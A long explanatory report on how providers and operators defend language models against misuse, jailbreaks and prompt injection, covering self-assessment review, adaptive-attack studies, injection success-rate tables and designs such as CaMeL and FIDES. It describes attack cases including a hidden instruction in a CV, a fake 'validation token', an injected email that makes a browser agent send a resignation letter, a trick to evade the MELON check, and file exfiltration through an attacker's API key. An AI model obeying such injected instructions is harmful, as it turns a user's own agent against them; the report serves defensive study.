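### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Some misuse becomes clear only after the model has answered, sometimes many times. Providers therefore also review past conversations, where they can use slower methods without delaying responses. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes tracking violations by users and customers, taking automated action in some cases and using human review for difficult ones.

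*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic method in which the model assesses the conversation it has just had. After each response, a short added instruction prompts Claude to report whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is still in the prompt cache, so the model has to process only the instruction and write a few tokens. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

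A 1% false-positive rate is too high for automatic blocking. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Among a million conversations, the method would correctly flag 780 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* confirms that the system doesn't block anything by itself. Its flags are used in later review, and Anthropic may retain the flagged conversations, which reduces users' privacy but helps Anthropic find misuse its other methods miss. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale cases of this kind since June 2026.

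Review can't undo an answer that has already reached the user. It is mainly useful for preventing the next one, by closing an account or improving a classifier. Providers can also use it to spot many accounts working together.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes now

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has broken the safeguards of every system it has examined, but the work is getting harder. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), the institute's Xander Davies says the time needed to jailbreak some models has risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

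Jailbreak resistance varies widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Protection is strongest where providers have invested in it, so an operator can't assume that safeguards built against bioweapons also stop harassment or fraud. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak either. In Davies's data, capability scores explain only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance.

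In more recent tests, contractors at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 produce working attacks on known software flaws. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, though four sessions produced a working attack with help from a second, less capable model. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline. These results can't be compared directly with the institute's 7 hours, because the subjects, testers and standards of success differ.

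*One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, from the bug-bounty programme 0DIN, tests several models against a catalogue of known jailbreaks and finds that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is probably too low, because testing stopped early when Anthropic suspended access to the model.

That suspension is a reason not to rely too much on tests before release. Anthropic had reported over 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 without a universal jailbreak, but within weeks of the launch a jailbreak prompted US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned by July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute had announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks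 against the best-defended systems, and such automation can make hours of human effort a poor measure of protection.

Hours of effort also measure only how hard a jailbreak is to discover. Once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker may need only minutes. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores ease of discovery separately from how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how much labour it takes to turn into an attack. Such a scale would help settle disputes like the one in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, where a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

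### Why these layers belong to the provider

An operator that receives finished text over an API can't use refusal training, which changes the model's weights, or probes, which need activations that exist only on the machines running the model. Reviewing accounts requires seeing traffic across many customers, which a single operator can't do.

An operator could run its own input and output classifiers, but they would protect only its own application. Suppose a thousand operators had to filter weapons questions themselves and 990 did it well. Someone looking for weapons instructions would go to one of the other ten and get them from the same model. Because the least careful operator limits how well prohibited knowledge is protected, the filter has to run where all requests pass through. When another company hosts the model, the contract determines who runs that filter.

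A central classifier is also quicker to fix. When Anthropic added the new classifier to Fable 5, operators didn't have to change their software. Open-weight models lack this advantage, and Davies found them about 15 times easier to compromise than closed models.

### What is left to the operator

An operator can do some filtering more easily than the provider because it knows what its application is for. A general chatbot must answer chemistry students' questions, but a furniture shop's chatbot can refuse every chemistry question except those about cleaning a sofa. The shop can list its allowed topics in the system prompt and use a small classifier to check whether each message concerns furniture, orders or returns. It should test these limits with real customer questions, since rejecting complaints about a broken bed will hurt the business more than answering an occasional off-topic request.

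The operator may also need its own moderation for content that the provider allows but the application shouldn't, such as crude jokes in a children's reading app. The operator's filters can't replace the provider's. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five lightweight defences that need no retraining, including input filters and safety instructions in the system prompt. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with elaborate reasoning consistently got past them. The ten models tested were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so the results are better evidence about lightweight filters than about leading models.

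The operator's software must also handle blocks by the provider. A streaming classifier can stop an answer halfway through a sentence or a command that other software is meant to run. The application should discard unfinished commands and tell the user that the answer is incomplete.

Finally, the operator can help the provider tell individual users apart. Suppose one of the shop's 20,000 customers keeps asking the assistant for weapons instructions. The provider sees only that the prohibited requests come from the shop's account, so it can either tolerate them or suspend the account and cut off the other 19,999 customers. If the shop labels each request with an identifier for the customer who sent it, the provider can count that customer's blocked requests, refuse further requests from them, or ask the shop to close their login. Some APIs have an optional field for this identifier.

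The label can be a random code stored with the customer's record, so it doesn't have to reveal who the customer is. An email address reveals too much, and so does a simple hash of one (a fixed-length code computed from the address), because anyone with a list of addresses can compute the same codes and compare them. The code should stay the same between visits so that a blocked customer can't start again by logging out and back in. For visitors without a login, the shop can use a code for each session, though this is easier to evade. Labels are also less effective if the shop lets a customer open several accounts, since each account gets its own label.

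Some providers now also ask operators to take part in the review. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service that Anthropic opened to eligible customers in November 2026. Automated monitoring looks for misuse spread over several requests, while the conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic receives information about each alert but can't read the conversation, so the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back. To act on a flagged transcript, that team has to know which user it came from, so the operator needs to keep its own record linking each request to a login.

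## Prompt injection: what the provider can train into the model

Refusal training works on content that the provider never wants the model to produce. Prompt injection is harder to train against because the injected text may ask for something ordinary. For example, "Send me last month's invoices" is a normal request from the owner of a mailbox but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. The model has to judge whose request it is and can misjudge.

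### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, the database attack, is dangerous because it suggests a cure that language models don't have. Many web developers know SQL injection and assume that prompt injection is the same problem. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the piece, by David C, one of its technical directors, in December 2025.

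Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. To find a customer's orders by surname, a shop's website sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the orders whose surname is ___", and sends the surname separately. The command is already fixed when the surname is added, so the database only compares the surname with those on file. If someone enters "delete all orders", the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. This works for every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

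A language model's task is never fixed before it reads the data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it for interview. The model predicts each next token from both the recruiter's request and the hidden instruction. Training can reduce the hidden instruction's influence, but it only shifts probabilities, so it can't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

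David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead, the security term for a privileged component that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. For example, a program that can open every file on a computer might fetch a payroll file for a user who isn't allowed to see it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check the user's permissions before it acts. A language model is "inherently confusable", in David C's phrase, because the attacker manipulates the model's own judgement about whose instruction to follow. He concludes that organisations should expect some risk to remain, distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and not use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had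 come to depend on databases without protecting them.

This argument shows that the way models work provides no guarantee against prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained model will fail. The failure rate could be one in ten or one in a million, depending on the training and the attacker.

### Ranking instructions and training on injected examples

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. The operator's system prompt outranks the user's message, and the user's message outranks anything in a document or tool result. If a furniture shop's system prompt limits the assistant to furniture and a customer asks for a limerick about cats, the model should follow the system prompt. If a product page contains an instruction to issue a refund, the model should ignore that instruction.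 The model should still follow a lower-ranked request that conflicts with nothing above it, such as a customer's request for an answer in Spanish.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, note that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, used such a hierarchy. They also describe how to fine-tune a model on examples of injection, following an earlier method called StruQ:

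1. Collect tens of thousands of tasks, many of which pair an instruction with some data, such as "correct the grammar" and a paragraph to correct.
2. Have the undefended model answer each task, and keep its answers as the targets. This preserves the model's usual style.
3. Leave half of the examples alone, and insert an attacker's instruction into the data of the other half.
4. Train the model to give the target answer either way.

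If x is the whole input, including any injection, and y is the target answer, training reduces

loss = −log p(y | x).

The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to the corrected paragraph, even though the paragraph contains an instruction to print "Hacked!". Training on the untouched half of the examples keeps the model able to do ordinary tasks.

Some injections contain an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. A subtler kind gives a fake answer to the user's task, so that the task appears finished, and then adds a fake new instruction. A model trained on both kinds may resist them but still follow a kind that was not in its training data.

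### Protection that the operator can switch on

Training of this kind changes the model for every customer, so any loss of quality also affects those whose applications never read outside text. Chen and colleagues propose instead that the provider prepare the protection and each operator decide when to use it.

Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a list of numbers. A DefensiveToken is an extra embedding that corresponds to no word. The provider leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the embeddings of five such tokens, t, which go in front of the input:

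loss(t) = −log p(y | t, x)

The training examples are of the same kind as before. The five tokens contain about 20,000 numbers in total, whereas the models in the experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training the tokens took an hour on four Nvidia A100 chips. The provider has to do the training because the calculation runs backwards through the entire model, but the operator only has to choose whether to include the tokens. Without them, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

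In the largest test of DefensiveTokens, with more than 31,000 examples, injections written by hand succeeded 0.24% of the time, averaged over four open-weight models. The rate was between 0.20% and 0.51% for defences that changed the weights, and more than 11% for each of three defences that an operator could add through the prompt. The tokens did much worse against an attacker who used the model's internal calculations to search for effective strings of characters. They cut that attacker's success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%.

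The furniture shop could use such tokens when a request includes a supplier's web page and omit them when it contains only the shop's own text. On a hosted model, the platform would first have to offer the option. Having the protection on by default would be safer, because an operator who has never heard of prompt injection won't know to switch it on.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

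Many other defences show a gap similar to the one between 0.24% and 48.8%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that the original tests had used attacks too weak to show whether the defences worked. Many of those tests had replayed a fixed list of attacks that had worked on earlier models.

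Their own attacks all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some injections or jailbreaks, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to find which changes to the text would help.
- A reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
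- A search attack has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, over many generations.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences by hand.

For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for both |
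| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
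| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

MetaSecAlign's training held the attack success rate to 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and calendars, when the attacks came from the benchmark's fixed list. Against StruQ, which had trained the model to ignore instructions in the data, successful attacks often posed as the system's own instructions. One claimed that the software receiving the answer needed a "validation token" on the first line, and gave the word the attacker wanted as the token.

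The detectors failed for a related reason. One missed a note saying that a new company policy required staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. The note reads like ordinary office mail, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block much legitimate mail. MELON runs the agent a second time, telling it only to summarise what its tools returned, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls as before. Attackers who knew this got past it by adding a line that told any system that was only summarising to ignore the injected instructions.

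People were the best attackers. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the human competitors together succeeded in every case, while the search attack succeeded in 69%.

These results show that a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of security. They are weaker evidence of how much work an attack would take in practice, because the researchers were testing only whether each defence could be broken. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave the search attack the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker may not get. The percentages in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

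Nasr and colleagues identify one kind of training that has produced meaningful robustness in earlier research, much of it on image recognition. It generates new attacks against the model as it changes during training, instead of preparing them all in advance. The model still becomes robust only to the kinds of attack that the search used to generate them can find.

### Putting an attacker inside the training loop

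Two months later, OpenAI described a system of this type for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The agent can click, type and read pages in the user's logged-in accounts, so an injected instruction could come from any email, shared document or web page it opens. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the loop works like this:

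1. A language model acting as the attacker drafts an injection.
2. A simulator shows what the browser agent would do on meeting it, and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before committing to a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for attacks that work, so it improves with practice.
5. OpenAI trains the browser agent to ignore the new attacks, concentrating on those that currently succeed, and releases the updated agent.

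The attacker then targets the improved agent. OpenAI also uses the successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent.

In one attack that the system found, a malicious email in the user's inbox tells the agent to send the chief executive a letter of resignation. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the letter on the user's behalf. Other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers hadn't found.

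OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because its own attacker can read the agent's private reasoning and see why an attempt failed. OpenAI can also retrain the model. Operators have access to neither the reasoning nor the weights, including those that buy their model through Amazon Web Services, which makes the customer responsible for defending against prompt injection. OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so it doesn't show how much the loop helped. The company says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people.

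### Success rates in the latest tests

Since the study by Nasr and colleagues (2025), model providers have published more results against attackers who adapt, and have begun to test together. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, with co-authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Such competitions test defences against human attackers, who did best in the 2025 study.

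The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. The table draws on a post by Anthropic and on accounts of its system cards by VentureBeat, TechFeed, The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026). "Safeguards" are protections Anthropic adds around the trained model.

| Model | Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Adaptive | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attempts; 1.4% with safeguards | Anthropic |
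| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Desktop, with reasoning | Adaptive | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Desktop, with reasoning | Adaptive | Up to 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with reasoning | Adaptive | 1 | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
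| Opus 5 | Coding, tools and desktop | Prepared attacks | 1 | 0.2% | TechFeed |
| Opus 5 | Coding, tools and desktop | Prepared attacks | Up to 15 | 2.0% | TechFeed |

The tests changed along with the models, so the rows don't form a trend. No coding attack succeeded against Opus 4.6, while 7.03% succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. The increase is more likely due to a stronger attacker than a weaker model, since Gray Swan's attacker, with longer training, became far more successful against Opus 5.

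A model's resistance to prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 was never broken in one test and was broken more than half the time in another. An agent that operates a desktop reads whatever is on the screen and can click on any of it, which gives an attacker more opportunities than a coding task does. A coding result is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in an application that controls a screen.

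Training provides only part of the protection. In Anthropic's browser tests, moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 lowered the attack success rate against the model alone from 13.8% to 8.0%. Adding improved safeguards lowered it to 1.9% for Sonnet and 1.4% for Opus, so the safeguards reduced it more than the better model did. An operator who builds its own browser agent on the API should find out which of these safeguards it will get.

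Browser results have since improved. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional testers attack the model in 129 web environments kept out of its training, and their attacks succeeded much more often than the coding attacks did. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. These scenarios are not a random sample of browser tasks, and the result applies to Anthropic's own software. Even with a random sample, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 2.3% of scenarios (three divided by 129, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

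The last two rows of the table come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the two government institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work widely. Its figures aren't comparable with those from the older Gray Swan benchmark it replaced, on which Claude models had almost no room left to improve. The attacks are strong, but nobody tuned them to the model under test, so the low rates are less impressive than they look. On this benchmark, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.5% within fifteen attempts.

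Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reports, but it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in Anthropic's agent tests. Resisting injected instructions and refusing harmful users are separate skills, so an operator that needs both has to check each one.

In some settings, cheaper models now resist prompt injection nearly as well as leading ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in tasks that involve operating a graphical interface. An assistant that only reads product pages and answers questions may therefore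 lose little protection by using the cheaper model.

In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and between 2.94% and 3.77% for attacks arriving through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the relevant ones for agents.

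Google's system card for Gemini 3, which Gemini 4 has since replaced, described resistance to injection only in relative terms, according to VentureBeat. An operator who knows only that a model is more resistant than its predecessor can't tell whether attacks succeed 2% or 60% of the time. In the older Gray Swan test, where attackers broke Opus 4.5 63% of the time within a hundred attempts, The Decoder reports rates of up to 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

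### When a low success rate is enough

Training clearly makes injections fail more often, but people who defend applications disagree about how much that matters. Some think that cutting the success rate from several per cent to a fraction of one per cent prevents most of the harm. Others think the remaining attacks matter most, because a determined attacker keeps trying until something works. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* leans towards the second view, calling a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker a meaningful risk.

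The first view fits attackers who spread one piece of text widely and don't care whom they catch. Suppose an attacker plants the same instruction where a thousand assistants will each read it once. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, about two would follow it. At the 3.1% that Schneier on Security reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 31 would. If each success costs a victim $100, the better-trained model reduces the total loss from $3,100 to $200. This attacker gets no second try at any one target and probably never learns why most attempts failed.

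An attacker who wants something from one particular company can instead open an account with the same provider, build a copy of the company's assistant and rehearse there. The company sees only the finished attack, so counting failed attempts in its logs won't reveal the rehearsals. The copy won't be perfect, since the attacker has to guess at the system prompt and the tools. But practice can matter more than the model's training, as it did for the Gray Swan attacker that rehearsed on its test scenarios, so the company would learn almost nothing about its risk from the 0.2% figure.

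However, Opus 5 withstood all 200 attempts in most of Anthropic's desktop scenarios. An operator can't tell from a published average whether its own task is one of the resistant ones, so it needs to test its application against an attacker that adapts.

Retraining also limits how long a successful attack remains useful. When OpenAI sees an attack in the wild, it can add it to its training loop and send every Atlas user an updated agent, which forces the attacker to start again. This helps most when attackers reuse their methods, because the provider then has a chance to notice. It does not protect anyone the attack reaches before the update.

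How much harm a single successful injection can do matters more than any of these conditions. If the worst it can do is add a silly word to a comparison of lamps, the shop can rely on a well-trained model and accept an occasional failure. If the same assistant can pay suppliers, David C advises planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. A single payment of $50,000 would equal 500 of the $100 losses above, and no published attack success rate is low enough to make that risk acceptable unless the shop limits what the assistant can pay.

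## Prompt injection: what the operator has to build around the model

An operator can't retrain the model, but it decides what the model can read, what it can do and where its answers can go. Those decisions should assume that some injections will succeed. In order of priority, the operator should:

1. Remove tools and data that the task doesn't need.
2. Retrieve only what the current user may see.
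3. Check every tool call in ordinary code.
4. Control where output can send data.
5. Ask a person before consequential actions.
6. Log what the model read and did.

The first four can work even if the model obeys the attacker completely. Asking a person works only if that person notices the problem, and logs mostly help after the attack.

Attackers have already planted injections in ordinary web pages. Vaughan (2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 injection techniques in such pages. That number doesn't measure how many pages carry an injection or how often one works. There is less evidence of large losses. In September 2025, The Economist quoted Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", as saying that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

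### Taking away tools and data

Security engineers call the first measure least privilege, which means each component gets only the access its task requires. A furniture shop's assistant needs the returns policy and the current customer's orders, but not the supplier invoices or the ability to email any address.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that are much more dangerous together than apart: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An injection in the untrusted content can make the model fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

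Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things outside itself or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

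Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it without real data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An assistant that reads only trusted senders' mail can't summarise most of an inbox, and one without real data is useful mainly for testing, so restricting outgoing mail will usually be the practical choice.

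An agent's access can also change partway through a session. The agent might browse the web with no access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. Meta describes this as a one-way switch. The connection has to stay off because any hostile text the agent read on the web is still in its context window.

Willison thinks the rule is useful but objects that it treats A and C together as safe. For example, an assistant that reads customer reviews and edits a shop's public product pages may have no private data, but a hostile review could make it vandalise every page. Combining A and B can also cause harm. If an assistant reads a forged invoice and tells the accounts team that a supplier's bank details have changed, an employee may pay the attacker. Meta accepts that its rule doesn't cover less serious results such as misinformation in an answer. The rule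 is therefore a good test for data theft, but the operator still has to work out what an attacker could do with each remaining tool.

### Checking permissions and tool calls in code

An assistant often has wider access than the person using it. Suppose the shop's search tool returns complaints from all customers, and the system prompt instructs the model to mention only the current customer's. A successful injection could make the model reveal other customers' complaints. The shop's software should take the customer's identity from the login and filter the records before the model sees them.

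Microsoft describes an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker posts an issue (a public bug report) in a public project, asking the assistant to post information from a private project as a comment. The attack works only if the assistant can read both projects, so a credential limited to the public one would prevent this leak. A credential doesn't determine how the assistant should use the access it has, however. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

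The operator's software then has to check each tool call before carrying it out. Some checks are simple, such as a spending limit or a rule that an order must belong to the logged-in customer. Others are harder. If an assistant's job includes messaging colleagues, a message an attacker asked for may look just like one the user wanted.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* is a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft (discussed in Willison, 2025). Its main principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six designs that enforce this by restricting what the agent can do.

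### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies a similar principle. It builds on Willison's proposal to split an agent into two models, only one of which reads untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to message Bob about a meeting at 3 p.m. and to find his address in the team's chat channel. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use much the same task as an example. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

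1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: read the channel, find Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the channel's messages without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others.
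5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The program exists before any untrusted text arrives, so an injection in the channel can't add a step that forwards the messages elsewhere. It can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The label shows that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy can block anything sent to it. But Bob's real address would have the same label, so this policy would also block the legitimate task. The operator could have the program look Bob up in a trusted staff directory, or ask the user to confirm the address.

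CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the whole program before it starts. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has a path that skips the approval, the checker sends that path back to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program before any tool runs.

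A program can also leak information through the branch it takes. Suppose it sends "yes" if a private file mentions redundancies and "no" if it doesn't. Neither word comes from the file, but the recipient learns whether the file mentions redundancies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that labels that track data are not enough for every program if they ignore these branches. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap.

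A system of several agents can be insecure even if each agent uses CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read job applications from a database, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated them. They hid an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent put a summary of the applications into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by making the agents pass instructions and data separately.

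### What CaMeL costs, and who has adopted it

The CaMeL defence stops nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark, but it also stops agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three of the benchmark's task groups, which cover banking, workplace chat and travel. An automated attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, and its only feedback was whether earlier attempts had worked.

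| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without a defence | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Adaptive attacks that succeeded against CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.5% |

Without a defence, the same attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. The few successes against CaMeL were all in travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a separate run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

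CaMeL fails at some tasks because the privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen. For example, it needs to know in advance what format a search tool's results will have. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points to other tasks that don't fit the design at all because their steps are in untrusted data, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. CaMeL also uses more compute. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

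These limits hinder stronger models less. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They also extended AgentDojo to groups of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and never with the researchers' fix. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so for that model the test showed a drawback but no benefit. However, the attacks were predetermined, and an attacker who adapted them might have succeeded more often.

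A looser design can reduce task completion less, depending on the work. Progent restricts an agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. In tests by Ma and colleagues, it lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the same model completed 6.7% of tasks with Progent and 46.7% without it. An operator should therefore test such a design on its own tasks before relying on either result.

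No mainstream agent framework is known to have adopted CaMeL itself by late 2026. The nearest is Microsoft's Agent Framework, which added a related system called FIDES in May. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and marks how confidential it is. Before a sensitive tool runs, FIDES checks the labels of what the model has read. If a bug report tricks an agent into opening a file of passwords, FIDES lets the agent read the file but then blocks it from posting a public comment, because it has read something private.

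Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, an agent using FIDES can choose each step as it goes. By default, FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model and gives it to a quarantined one. But FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. If they forget to label a tool, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, which is dangerous. The security firm Sophos, writing before FIDES came out, said that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed. Most operators will therefore have to write their own checks or accept an experimental feature.

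### Controlling where output can send data

A model can leak data without an obvious tool for sending it, such as email. If it writes a web address that ends in a customer's phone number, the server at that address receives the number as soon as someone opens the link. Image links are worse because many applications load images automatically. A web search or page request can also carry data out.

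Willison considers outside communication the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. The furniture shop could show answers as plain text, with links only to its own pages. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began to release widely in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests, so an injection may still distort an answer but has fewer ways to send data out.

Many applications use an allowlist, a list of approved destinations, but an approved site can sometimes pass data to an attacker. Willison describes several cases:

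- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact Anthropic's own API. Researchers made it upload a user's files there with the attacker's API key, so the files went to the attacker's account.
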